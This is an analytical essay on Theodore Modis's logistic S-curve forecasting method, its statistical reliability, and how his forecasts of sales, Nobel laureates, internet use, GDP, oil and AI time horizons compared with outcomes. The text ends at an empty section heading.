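# Theodore Modis's forecasting record and the reliability of logistic-curve fits

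## How Modis turns a logistic curve into a forecast

Theodore Modis, born in Greece in 1943, is a physicist who forecasts by fitting S-shaped curves to historical data and extending them into the future. He worked in particle physics at CERN, then at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and later founded Growth Dynamics, a forecasting consultancy in Switzerland. Much of his approach comes from Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist who had already used such curves to describe energy use and the growth of railways.

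Modis has applied the method to product sales, AIDS deaths and world population, and since 2002 to history as a whole. From his work on history, he concludes that the pace of change in human affairs is at or near its peak and will decline. He contrasts this with the idea of a technological singularity, a hypothesised point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to follow. He uses the same three-parameter formula for his sales forecasts and his forecast for civilisation.

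### The logistic curve and its life cycle

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, puts the law behind the curve in words: the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains. Rabbits in a fenced field are the textbook case. A few rabbits have few young, so the population at first grows slowly in absolute terms. When the field holds nearly as many as its grass can feed, growth is slow again. It is fastest halfway. The formula is

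f(t) = M / (1 + exp(−α(t − t0)))

Here M is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. Modis also calls it the niche capacity. The midpoint, t0, is when the quantity reaches half its ceiling, and α sets the steepness. Far below the ceiling, the quantity grows by roughly a fraction α per unit of time, so an α of 0.1 per year means growth of about 10 percent a year. The climb from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/α, or 44 years in this case.

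Modis calls the rate of growth of a logistic curve its life cycle. Mathematically it is the derivative:

f′(t) = αM / [(1 + exp(−α(t − t0))) × (1 + exp(α(t − t0)))]

The growth rate is bell-shaped and peaks at the midpoint, where it equals αM/4. The table uses Modis's example values of 100 for the ceiling M, 0.1 for α and year 50 for the midpoint. The last column shows the pure exponential that the S-curve resembles in its early years.

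| Year | Level on the S-curve | Growth per year (life cycle) | Level on the matching exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 0.45 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 11.9 | 1.05 | 13.5 |
| 40 | 26.9 | 1.97 | 36.8 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 2.50 | 100.0 |
| 60 | 73.1 | 1.97 | 271.8 |
| 70 | 88.1 | 1.05 | 738.9 |
| 90 | 98.2 | 0.18 | 5,459.8 |

Until about year 20, an observer with slightly noisy data could not tell the exponential from the S-curve. By year 50 the exponential is twice as high, and the gap keeps widening after that. The S-curve is symmetric, so it grows as fast in year 70 as it did in year 30. A forecaster who has estimated the three parameters from the early part of a process can therefore estimate how high it will go and when it will slow down, with a margin of error that depends on how much of the curve the data cover.

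### When the curve applies

Modis claims that logistic growth is a law of nature, whereas many people fit S-curves because the shape is convenient. He calls a disproved forecast "tantamount to violating this law". In his account, the law requires a "species" that can multiply and a niche of finite size, and the members of the species compete for what the niche offers. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he estimated that he had made between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic fits in 22 years.

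The species can also be something that isn't alive, such as a product. Each unit of a successful product attracts new customers by word of mouth, until the market runs out of people who want one. Rumours and diseases likewise spread from people who have them to people who don't. In a section he wrote for *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods by many specialists, Modis traces the idea to Alfred Lotka, who argued in 1925 that manufactured products spread through society much as biological populations grow. Modis applies the idea of competition well beyond Lotka's products. He writes in the same section that diseases compete for victims and that possible accidents compete for the chance to happen.

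Modis asks that the species be well defined and stable. He thinks the Soviet Union meets this condition better than the United States because it began at a definite moment and its mix of cultures changed little afterwards, while the United States took 150 years to form and has kept absorbing newcomers since.

Modis accepts two grounds for using the curve in a given case. The first is knowledge of the mechanism, which means the forecaster can identify something that multiplies and the limited resource for which it competes. The second is a close fit between the data and a large section of an S-curve. Modis is willing to infer logistic growth from the fit alone, on the principle that what walks and quacks like a duck is a duck, though he says that identifying the species as well adds confidence. Marchetti was less strict. When Modis suggested to him that anything that grows will fit a logistic,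 Marchetti agreed and added that so will "anything that begins and ends an existence". Modis took this as a provocation and replied that establishing a natural law requires a little more.

The forecaster must also decide what to count. For a new product, Modis fits the running total of sales, because the market will eventually fill up. For the world's population, he fits the number of people alive at each date, not the total who have ever lived. The choice is harder for Microsoft. If the company is a passing phenomenon, like a very large product, the forecaster should fit the S-curve to its cumulative revenue, and annual revenue will rise and then fall. If the company is here to stay, the forecaster should fit the S-curve to annual revenue, which will level off and remain high. Modis says that the two forecasts differ dramatically and that no universal rule settles the choice, though he leaned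 towards fitting cumulative revenue.

The last requirement is that "natural circumstances" continue, by which Modis means every type of event that occurred during the period the data cover. He writes that no niche in nature was ever left partly filled under such circumstances, and he thinks this is why logistic curves can forecast at all. When marketers asked whether his projections showed what would happen if they did nothing, he told them the projections showed what would happen if they kept taking the same kinds of action as before. He did not count a competitor's powerful new product as an objection either, because competitors had launched many such products in the past and the curve already reflected their effect. Reading notes on his book *Predictions*, posted as *s curves theodore modis* (2024), quote a case in which a product followed his projected curve for three years despite new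 marketing programmes. Modis concluded that promotion, price and competition are present throughout a product's life and have no singular effect on it.

An event of a type without precedent in the data, such as a nuclear war, is a valid reason to doubt the forecast. A rival's new product is not, because events of that type plainly have precedents. Whether an event justifies doubt therefore depends largely on how one classifies it, and Modis gives no rule for less obvious cases.

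### From products to the whole of history

Modis treats history as a growth process in which complexity is the quantity that grows, though he concedes that nobody has a satisfactory definition of complexity or a practical way to measure it. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he argues that complexity behaves like a species in a niche, multiplying because a complex organism creates openings for further complexity around it, but only up to a limit. To explain the limit, he borrows from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who used "complexity catastrophe" for the point at which a network has too many links to adapt. In this analogy, the members of the species are the portions of complexity that successive turning points bring, and the limited resource is the total complexity that the system can ever accumulate.

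Modis calls the turning points milestones. For the 2002 paper he combined thirteen lists of major events, containing 302 dates in total. They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer and one of Modis's own. He sorted the dates into time intervals that grow longer towards the past, found that they formed clusters, and treated each cluster as one milestone with a single date. This gave him 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet. One milestone, dated to about 1950, combines the structure of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy.

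He then needed a number for the change that each milestone brought. Modis gets it from a definition of importance:

importance = complexity jump × time to the next milestone

A milestone is more important if it adds more complexity, and also if the world it creates lasts longer before the next upheaval. He next assumes that all the milestones are equally important. Calling that common importance I, and the time from milestone i to its successor ΔTᵢ, the complexity jump is

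ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

Suppose I is 100, in arbitrary units, and the dates are rounded. The industrial revolution (about 1800) came 100 years before the next milestone, modern physics, electricity and the automobile (about 1900), so its jump is 100/100 = 1. The 1900 milestone came 50 years before the milestone of 1950, so its jump is 2. The 1950 milestone came 45 years before the Internet (1995), so its jump is about 2.2. The calculation uses only the dates of the milestones and no information about the technologies themselves. The Internet has no jump until someone identifies the milestone that follows it, so 28 milestones yield only 27 jumps.

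The method depends on the assumption that the milestones are equally important, which Modis knows is an approximation. In 2002 he argued that if one keeps only the greatest events, their average importance is large and the differences between them are comparatively small. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he still defends the assumption as a reasonable simplification, because he chose each milestone for having reshaped everything that came after it.

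Modis plots the jumps against each milestone's position in the sequence, with equal spacing from 1 for the Big Bang to 28 for the Internet, instead of against calendar time. The gaps between milestones shrink from billions of years to decades, so on an ordinary time axis the curve would lie flat for almost the whole history of the universe and then shoot up at the right-hand edge. No logistic or exponential function of time describes that shape adequately. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, describes his horizontal axis as a kind of "logistic" time scale.

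Modis fits the life cycle to these points because each one is an amount of change, not a running total. He extends the fitted bell curve to estimate the jumps of future milestones, then divides importance by each jump to get the number of years until the next milestone. If the extended curve gave the Internet a jump of 2.5 in the units of the example, the next milestone would follow after 100/2.5 = 40 years, in 2035. With a jump of 10, it would have followed after 10 years, in 2005.

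Modis's 2002 and 2022 papers define complexity differently. In 2002 complexity was the running total, which followed an S-curve, and only its rate of growth could fall. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2022), entropy, roughly the disorder or information content of a system, is the running total, and complexity is the rate at which entropy grows, so complexity itself rises and falls. Modis gives the example of cream in coffee. The cup is easy to describe before mixing, when the cream sits on top, and afterwards, when it is uniform, but hard to describe in between, while the swirls last. He grants that the link between entropy and complexity follows from his chosen definitions and does not hold rigorously in every case. The calculation from the dates is the same under either definition.

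### The argument against a singularity

Jumps that grow exponentially from one milestone to the next lead to a singularity. If each jump is twice as large as the last, each gap is half as long. After a gap of 40 years, the next gaps would be 20, 10, 5 and so on. Together they add up to 80 years, so infinitely many world-changing milestones would have to fit into that time. If the jumps follow a logistic life cycle instead, the gaps shrink in much the same way at first, then lengthen.

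Modis holds that natural growth that looks exponential always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. His main opponent is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who used Modis's milestone data in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to support the opposite conclusion. Kurzweil accepts that exponential trends end in S-curves, but he argues that the bend will come only after the singularity and that when one technology saturates, another takes over.

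To counter the first reply, Modis estimates how much more a trend can grow while it still looks exponential. An exponential runs 15 percent above its matching S-curve when the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, around year 31 in the table. Past that point, he thinks, nobody could confuse the two. But a process below about 10 percent of its ceiling is too young to affect society seriously, just as rabbits can still eat a seedling under a tenth of the tree's final height. A trend that looks exponential and already matters must lie between these limits, so it can grow by a further factor of roughly seven to ten, which he considers too little to be alarming.

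Modis answers the second reply by arguing that successions of S-curves saturate too. Small curves follow one another inside a larger curve, which also has a ceiling. As the larger curve nears that ceiling, the small ones become shorter and add less, so faster turnover can be a sign that the larger curve is nearing its limit. Modis imagines a worker on a computer maker's loading dock who notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. The worker could infer that the underlying technology is about 87 percent used up.

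In his 2012 chapter, Modis adds that some of the trends Kurzweil relies on had already begun to slow, and that societies tend to rein in runaway processes without anyone planning it. Instead of a singularity, he expects milestones to keep arriving, but at longer and longer intervals, after a peak that his 2002 fit placed at about 1990.

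## How much of the curve must be seen before a fit is reliable

A forecast of the ceiling is most useful early in a process, while the ceiling is still far away. But early data barely constrain it, because logistic growth far below the ceiling is almost exponential, so curves with very different ceilings can fit the same data about equally well.

### Two ceilings, one set of early data

Far below the ceiling, the exponential term in the denominator of the logistic formula is much larger than 1, so the formula is close to

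f(t) ≈ M × exp(α(t − t0)) = [M × exp(−αt0)] × exp(αt)

The ceiling M and the midpoint t0 now appear only inside the square bracket, where they combine into a single number. Early data can determine α and that number, but many pairs of M and t0 produce it. For example, a ceiling ten times higher gives the same number if the midpoint is later by ln(10)/α.

The table compares two logistic curves with α = 0.5. One has a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint at time 10, and the other has a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint 4.6 units of time later, at 14.6.

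| Time | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Second curve divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 4.74 | 4.97 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 1.12 |
| 8 | 26.9 | 35.6 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 91.1 | 1.82 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 937 | 9.43 |

The curves differ by about 5 percent at time 4 and 12 percent at time 6. If each measurement has an error of 10 percent, a forecaster at time 6 has little basis for choosing between them, although one process is 12 percent complete and the other 1.3 percent. Such a fit is underdetermined: very different parameter values match the data about equally well. The choice is easy by time 10, when the lower curve has already reached its midpoint.

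### What 35,000 simulated fits found

Modis ran into this problem in the mid-1980s, when he and the mathematician Alain Debecker began fitting S-curves to computer sales. They used simulations to measure the errors in such fits and published the results in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). They generated data from known logistic curves, added random noise, and fitted logistic curves to the noisy data. They made some 35,000 fits, varying the amount of noise and the share of the curve that the data covered.

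Each fit minimised a quantity called chi-square:

χ² = Σ [(yᵢ − f(tᵢ)) / σᵢ]²

Here yᵢ is a data point, f(tᵢ) is the height of the curve at that time, and σᵢ is the uncertainty of the point. A miss counts more when the point's uncertainty is smaller. Because Debecker and Modis knew the true parameters, they could tabulate the errors to expect on M, α and t0, each with a confidence level, for a given data error and share of the curve. A forecaster can use the tables before fitting anything, for example to see how much another two years of data would help.

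Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the error on the ceiling will be less than 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. In 2007, Modis gave the confidence level as 95 percent and the number of fits as 40,000. The 1994 abstract and a later paper by both men give the confidence level as 90 percent, which is almost certainly correct. If the errors are normally distributed, the margin at 95 percent confidence would be about ±24 percent.

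The errors grow quickly when less of the curve is visible. Using data from only the first 20 percent, Debecker and Modis found that a fit with a 10 percent lower α could have a ceiling twice as high. The two parameters trade off because a logistic quantity grows at a proportional rate of α(1 − f/M), where f is its current height and M is the ceiling. At a height of 20, a curve with α = 0.50 and a ceiling of 100 grows at a rate of 0.40, while one with α = 0.45 and a ceiling of 200 grows at 0.405. Two such curves can therefore pass through much the same points early on.

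### The same correlation in COVID-19 data

Debecker and Modis (2020) also used this negative correlation in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*. They fitted logistic curves to confirmed cases in the 25 most affected countries where the first wave was more than 95 percent complete. Countries with a lower α, and so a flatter curve, tended to have more cases in the end. They concluded that flattening the curve had probably increased the number of people infected. In the abstract of the version published in 2021, they give the simulated correlation as the motivation for the study.

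The simulation gives little support to the conclusion that slowing a real epidemic raises its final total. M and α were correlated across repeated estimates of the same curve, where the true values stayed fixed and only the random errors changed, so the correlation arose from the fitting. The comparison between countries also used raw case counts, so a large population could raise M for reasons unrelated to α. Daud (2021), in a *Comment* on the paper, reviewed other studies of flattening and found that they disagreed about its effect on total infections.

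The COVID-19 paper is a more informative check on the rule of thumb, though that was not its purpose. For each place it also includes an early fit, which uses data only up to the day with the most new cases, roughly the curve's midpoint. It gives the ceilings from these early fits an uncertainty of ±20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. The appendix lists the early and final ceilings for 26 curves (China has two, and New York stands in for the United States). The final ceiling was higher than the early one in all 26. It was more than 20 percent higher in 13, whereas the rule of thumb implies about three misses that large. In Britain and Ireland, the final ceiling was more than double the early one.

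Debecker and Modis attribute the gaps to government measures, which slowed the spread and lengthened the second half of the curve. That may well be right, but it doesn't make the forecasts reliable. Most of the lockdowns began one to three weeks before the peak, within the period the early fits covered, although their effect took about two weeks to appear. Someone who relied on the ±20 percent margin in April 2020 would have been wrong about half the time, and always in the same direction.

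### Errors that the tables leave out

The 1994 simulation could not have revealed this problem, because every data set in it came from a logistic curve. Its tables show the effect of random errors on a fit when the logistic is the right model, but not the risk that the process follows some other curve or changes course halfway.

Even when the model is right, a forecaster needs to know σᵢ to use the tables, and Modis concedes that this is rarely possible outside cases such as roulette. When he updated his curve for AIDS victims in the United States after ten years, the figures for the earlier years differed by up to 80 percent from the ones he had used, while the rule of thumb assumes 10 percent. Exact records don't solve the problem either, because σᵢ has to express how far the data depart from the trend. Several wartime years without a Nobel prize, for example, are recorded exactly but depart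 far from the trend. Measuring such departures requires already knowing the trend, so in practice Modis makes rough estimates. He also complains that forecasters who quote an error of ±10 percent usually mean 68 percent confidence, a level at which physicists would consider a discovery worthless.

Modis also warns that, whatever software one uses, a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse. To compensate, he fits the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling, "within reason". That fit usually gives recent points extra weight.

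Giving recent data more weight moves the estimate in the right direction, but there is no way to tell whether it moves it far enough. Weights are supposed to reflect the accuracy of the data, so this correction also treats recent figures as more accurate than the forecaster has reason to think they are. Modis applied it to his forecast of American Nobel laureates, which was still too low.

### When the curve may not be logistic

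Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, examine the risk that the 1994 tables omit. "Sigmoid" is the general name for S-shaped curves, of which the logistic is one. They write growth as

f′(t) = α × H(f) × f

where H is a damping factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. For a logistic curve, H = 1 − f/M, so the damping starts at once and increases in a straight line. Under that assumption, three error-free measurements are enough to calculate all the parameters, however early one takes them.

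But a real process need not slow down in a straight line. Suppose that H stays at 1 until the quantity reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to fall. Growth is then exponential up to the halfway point, and even an unlimited number of perfect measurements from before that point would fit a ceiling of 100 and a ceiling of 1,000 equally well. A forecaster who fits a logistic to such data will still get a definite ceiling, but it comes from the choice of formula. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

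They give a less artificial example with two simulated epidemics. In each, a tenth of the population differs from the rest in its immunity and in how long people take to become infectious. These properties differ between the two epidemics, yet the case counts are the same for 18 days and then diverge sharply. New products may behave in the same way. The first buyers are enthusiasts, and if the majority behaves differently, early sales contain no information about how many people will eventually buy.

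In another simulated epidemic, they refitted a logistic curve as the data came in. The estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real midpoint arrived. They report that early estimates of the ceiling tend to settle at about twice the current level. They therefore advise treating a ceiling fitted before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping is strong from the very start.

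This tendency undermines the rule of thumb in a way that Debecker and Modis did not discuss. If the fitted ceiling is about twice the current level, the data will appear to cover half of the curve, however little they really cover. In 2007 Modis stated the condition as half of the *fitted* S-curve. A forecaster whose data actually reach only 5 percent of the way up could get a fit that looks half complete and find an error of ±20 percent in the tables. Modis's own fit to the history of the universe put the peak of change at about 1990, with a last milestone dated 1995.

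Sandberg and colleagues also tested how much outside knowledge helps. They drew five points from the first 27 percent of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added noise, and estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating, which starts with a range of possible values and reweights them using the data. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. The test makes the task look easier than it is because they allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2. The true value is in the middle of that range, so even useless data would have given an average near 1. An independent limit on the ceiling, such as the size of the population in an epidemic, helps even more than knowing the growth rate.

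Sandberg and colleagues' evidence from real forecasts is weaker than their mathematics. They cite the geologist M. King Hubbert's 1956 prediction that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production has kept growing. They also cite a July 2020 paper in which Peipei Wang and colleagues predicted that COVID-19 would end with 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. However, Sandberg and colleagues did not count successful forecasts, and not all of the oil forecasts used a fitted sigmoid.

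Debecker and Modis agree with Sandberg and colleagues that early data can leave the ceiling uncertain, writing that fits to such data "can often accommodate very different values for the final ceiling". Both groups find that estimates improve greatly around the midpoint, though Sandberg and colleagues want data from both sides of it. Where the process may not be logistic, even data up to the midpoint can leave the ceiling uncertain, because curves can be identical up to that point and then level off at different heights.

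### A sigmoid fit to AI progress

A forecast from 2026 shows the same difficulty. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures an AI system by its time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it, and the tasks are mostly in software. METR fits an exponential to the results, and in 2025 it reported that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

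In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead fitted a sigmoid to the same data, using 15 leading models from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The fitted midpoint was 6 June 2025, so by their curve the fastest growth was already over. They also fitted a product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language models and one for reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. The midpoints of these were 21 November 2024 and 6 June 2026. The combined projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

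The single sigmoid matched the data far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they chose their curve to minimise that error, while METR fitted the logarithms of the time horizons. They offered the sigmoid as a plausible alternative that showed how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a rigorous forecast.

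A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released two months after the fitted midpoint, a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes near GPT-5 can't go much above four and a half hours.

The measurements had slightly exceeded that level before the paper appeared in February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the longest time horizon in mid-January at about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. By early March she had an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The central estimate is more than two and a half times the sigmoid's ceiling. Cotra had calculated that the old exponential trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she concluded that her own forecast,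 with a median of 24 hours, already looked much too conservative.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and showed some capabilities still growing exponentially, months after the two-sigmoid projection began to level off.

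METR has changed its tasks over this period, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and the individual time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing 12 hours by 2.3 gives about 5.2 hours, only a little above the sigmoid's ceiling. The doubling time is more robust, changing by less than 10 percent in every variation of that analysis.

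The unit of measurement matters more when looking for a bend in the curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth in time horizons, but the same progress would follow a different curve if measured by difficulty. Progress also varies with the kind of task. Newsroom America reported, for example, that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

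AI time horizons could still follow a logistic curve with a much higher ceiling. If the ceiling were 1,000 hours, the curve at 12 hours would be about 1 percent below an exponential, far too little to detect in data this noisy. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic: with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes".

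## How his forecasts of measurable quantities turned out

### A computer going out of production

The VAX 11/750, a successful minicomputer, was the first computer Modis fitted at Digital. It is the product mentioned in the first section, whose sales kept to his curve for three years despite new marketing programmes. In *Predictions* (1992), Modis recounts that in 1985 he concluded from its cumulative sales curve that it was phasing out. Most marketers disagreed, and attributed some of the recent weakness in sales to seasonal effects.

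The graph in the book has 28 quarterly points, all close to the S-curve. Digital launched the machine in October 1980, so only about 21 quarters had passed by the end of 1985. Some of the 28 points are presumably later results, and the forecast rested on fewer. Modis was still right about a turning point that people closer to the product denied, but the only account of the outcome is his own, and he introduces the case as one that "turned out to be a showcase". He adds that many products are harder to forecast because they share their niche with similar ones, so the forecaster has to fit their combined sales.

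### American Nobel laureates

Modis also fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative number of American Nobel laureates from 1901 to 1987, and forecast that fewer Americans would win in future. According to *Statistical Framework* (2024), an analysis of trends in the prizes, his curve implied about 235 American laureates by the end of 2002. There were 270, or 15 percent more. Modis puts his forecast's shortfall at 18 percent after ten years, presumably because he used a different date or count.

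The cumulative total makes his error look small because most of these laureates had already won when he fitted the curve. Going by the Nobel Foundation's lists, Americans won roughly 90 prizes between 1988 and 2002, so the total at the end of 1987 was about 180. The curve allowed for about 55 more. The number of new laureates was therefore over 60 percent higher than he forecast.

Golden and Zantek (2004) drew attention to the 18 percent error in *Inaccurate forecasts of the logistic growth model for nobel prizes*. They fitted the logistic by least squares with several standard algorithms, starting each search from different values to check that the solution was accurate. Modis replied in 2007 that they had missed that 18 percent was less than the error expected at 95 percent confidence if each data point was uncertain by 10 percent. He wrote that no natural law had failed and that he had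 "simply been unlucky".

The forecast holds up under the reply's 20 percent margin, but that margin is so wide that hardly any plausible outcome could have contradicted the forecast. A margin of 20 percent around 235 runs from 188 to 282. About 180 laureates were already on the list, so the range allows for anywhere from 8 to 102 new American winners in fifteen years.

The reply also seems to use the wrong margin. The ±20 percent rule applies to the final ceiling, and a forecast ten or fifteen years ahead should be more accurate because the curve has less time to diverge from the actual values. In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2019), Modis put the uncertainty at ±14 percent for the ceiling of world energy consumption, but at only about 4 percent upwards and 6 percent downwards for consumption in 2030.

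Modis later replaced the single curve with a model of competition between American laureates and all others, using data up to 2009. With X for the yearly number of American laureates and Y for the rest, the equations are

X′ = a₁X − b₁X² + c₁XY

Y′ = a₂Y − b₂Y² + c₂XY

The first two terms on each line are ordinary logistic growth. The last term lets each group's success speed up or slow down the other's. Modis found that each group was likely to win about half of all future prizes, and suggested checking again in a couple of decades. This was a large change from a forecast of American decline. The newer forecast looks better so far, since *Statistical Framework* finds that North America's cumulative share of the science and economics prizes was still rising in 2022.

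### Internet use

In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) wrote that "the boom years of Internet explosion are over". The share of people online was 68 percent in the United States, 45 percent in Europe and 8 percent in the rest of the world, and he saw its growth slowing everywhere. He expected no significant growth in the rest of the world for a couple of decades.

Modis expected little growth in internet use for two decades in his third group, the world outside the United States and Europe, but use there was already growing when his paper appeared. Developing countries make up most of the group, and the magazine Global Finance put the share of their people online at 2.8 percent in 2001, 7.8 percent in 2005, 21.2 percent in 2010 and an estimated 32.4 percent in 2014. The share rose by about 1.3 percentage points a year before his paper and by about 2.7 points a year in the five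 years after it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that collects these statistics, put the figure at about 35 percent for 2015. For 2025 it estimated that 6 billion people, or 74 percent of the world, were online, which works out to about 70 percent of people outside the United States and Europe.

A share of 8 percent was too early in the process to estimate the ceiling from a curve, so this miss is the kind one would expect from the simulations in the previous section. The American forecast is harder to excuse. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, report that Modis's fit levelled off at about 72 percent, while current American use is around 92 percent. With usage at 68 percent, the data would have covered 94 percent of the fitted curve. His rule of thumb allows an error of 20 percent when the data cover only half the curve, yet usage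 is already 28 percent above the fitted ceiling.

Fisher and Severini note that Modis called the forecast notional and acknowledged that later data could change the curve. They accept logistic fits for quantities with an inherent maximum, such as a percentage of a population, but object to applying them to history at large. Internet use has such a maximum, but knowing it did not improve the forecast. The fitted curve leveled off well below 100 percent, at a value that happened to be close to the latest data.

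### Microsoft

Modis made his two Microsoft forecasts in 2007 from inflation-adjusted quarterly revenue. He favoured the cumulative fit because he thought the company's niche "could well be half full", and he expected the forecast to hold unless Microsoft became, in effect, a different kind of company.

If the niche was half full, annual revenue was at its peak, and Microsoft would take in only as much over the rest of its life as it already had. Its annual reports show revenue of $51.1 billion for fiscal year 2007 and $281.7 billion for 2025. The 2007 figure is about $80 billion in 2025 prices, so revenue rose to about three and a half times its 2007 level after inflation. In real terms, the company took in more in fiscal years 2023 to 2025 than in its entire history up to mid-2007.

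Modis could answer that Microsoft did become a different species. It barely sold cloud computing in 2007, and by 2025 its cloud products, which include online versions of older software such as Office, brought in about $169 billion. But the remaining $113 billion is about 40 percent more than the whole company took in in 2007, after inflation, and on the curve he preferred, revenue should have been well past its peak by then. Some of that $113 billion comes from companies Microsoft bought, so how much of it belongs to the old species is debatable, and Modis set no test in advance for deciding.

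### National income and energy

In *Long-term GDP forecasts and the prospects for growth*, Modis (2013) gives the parameters of his fits, so anyone can calculate the values they imply for later years. He used data up to 2012 to fit American GDP per person, once in current dollars (nominal) and once corrected for inflation (real). The energy paper gives forecasts of American oil production based on data up to the spring of 2018.

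| Quantity | Modis's curve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US nominal GDP per person, 2024 | $57,900 | about $86,000 |
| US real GDP per person, 2024, in 2005 dollars | $52,400 | about $53,500 |
| Japanese nominal GDP per person, 2024 | ¥4.0 million | about ¥4.9 million |
| US crude oil production, 2020 | 4.1 billion barrels | 4.1 billion barrels |
| US crude oil production, 2025 | 2.9 billion barrels | about 5.0 billion barrels |

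The outcomes come from official statistics, with the real GDP figure converted to 2005 dollars using official growth rates.

Modis's logistic curve for nominal GDP per person in the United States had a ceiling of about $63,800 and was 78 percent complete in 2012. He expected growth to slow to 1.1 percent a year by 2020. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 2013 to 2017 rose above his 90 percent confidence band, and he presented them as too optimistic. Nominal GDP per person passed his ceiling in 2019, before the inflation that followed the pandemic.

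Modis's forecast of real GDP was good, but it was a less demanding test of the method. That curve was only 55 percent complete, and a logistic is almost straight around its midpoint, so extending a straight line would have done about as well. He inferred from the ratio of the two curves that American consumer prices would soon begin a gentle decline, but they rose by about 37 percent between 2012 and 2024.

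Modis considered Japan's nominal curve finished. It had levelled off in the early 1990s, and he wrote that there were "no uncertainties around this logistic fit". After twenty flat years, the economy rose again and is now about a fifth above the curve's ceiling. So a quantity may not stay level even after its curve has visibly flattened.

Oil production in the United States followed the bell-shaped life cycle closely for most of a century, and by 2008 the corresponding S-curve was 80 percent complete. Then hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, made it possible to extract oil from shale, and production rose sharply. Modis called this a "mutation" and treated fracked oil as a separate species with its own curve. The curve for conventionally extracted oil then fitted well again. The curve for fracked oil had its midpoint in February 2021, give or take a year and a half, and fell steeply afterwards.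 Total production matched his forecast for 2020, but by 2025 it was about 70 percent higher than he had forecast.

In the same paper he forecast that renewable sources other than hydropower would not overtake nuclear energy until 2035 or later. He used data from the oil company BP's yearly statistical review. The 2020 edition showed that these sources had overtaken nuclear in 2019, the year the forecast appeared in print.

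### Products that end and systems that change

The VAX 11/750 was a single design sold by one company, and newer machines were taking over its market. Digital could advertise it, but if the company had turned it into another product, the sales would have been counted under another name. Sales of a product like this eventually end, so a forecaster who can see that they have passed their peak knows a good deal about how many units are left to sell.

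Microsoft, a national economy and an energy supply have no such fixed identity. They take in new products and techniques while keeping the same name, and each addition can raise the ceiling. Modis's language of mutations and new species describes this well in hindsight, but in 2008 nobody could have told from the curve for American oil that a second one was about to start. Adding the second curve later does not help anyone who relied on the first.

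The misses were also all in the same direction. American laureates, internet users, Microsoft's revenue, nominal GDP in both countries, American oil and renewable energy came in above the curve. The bias of logistic fits towards low ceilings may explain part of this, and new technology or inflation the rest. These cases suggest that when Modis concludes that something open-ended is close to its limit, his estimate of the limit is more likely to be too low than too high. The evidence for the favourable half of the contrast is weaker, because it comes from a single product that he chose himself. A fair test would need the rest of his forecasts for Digital, including the ones that failed.

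### Why he has no overall accuracy rate

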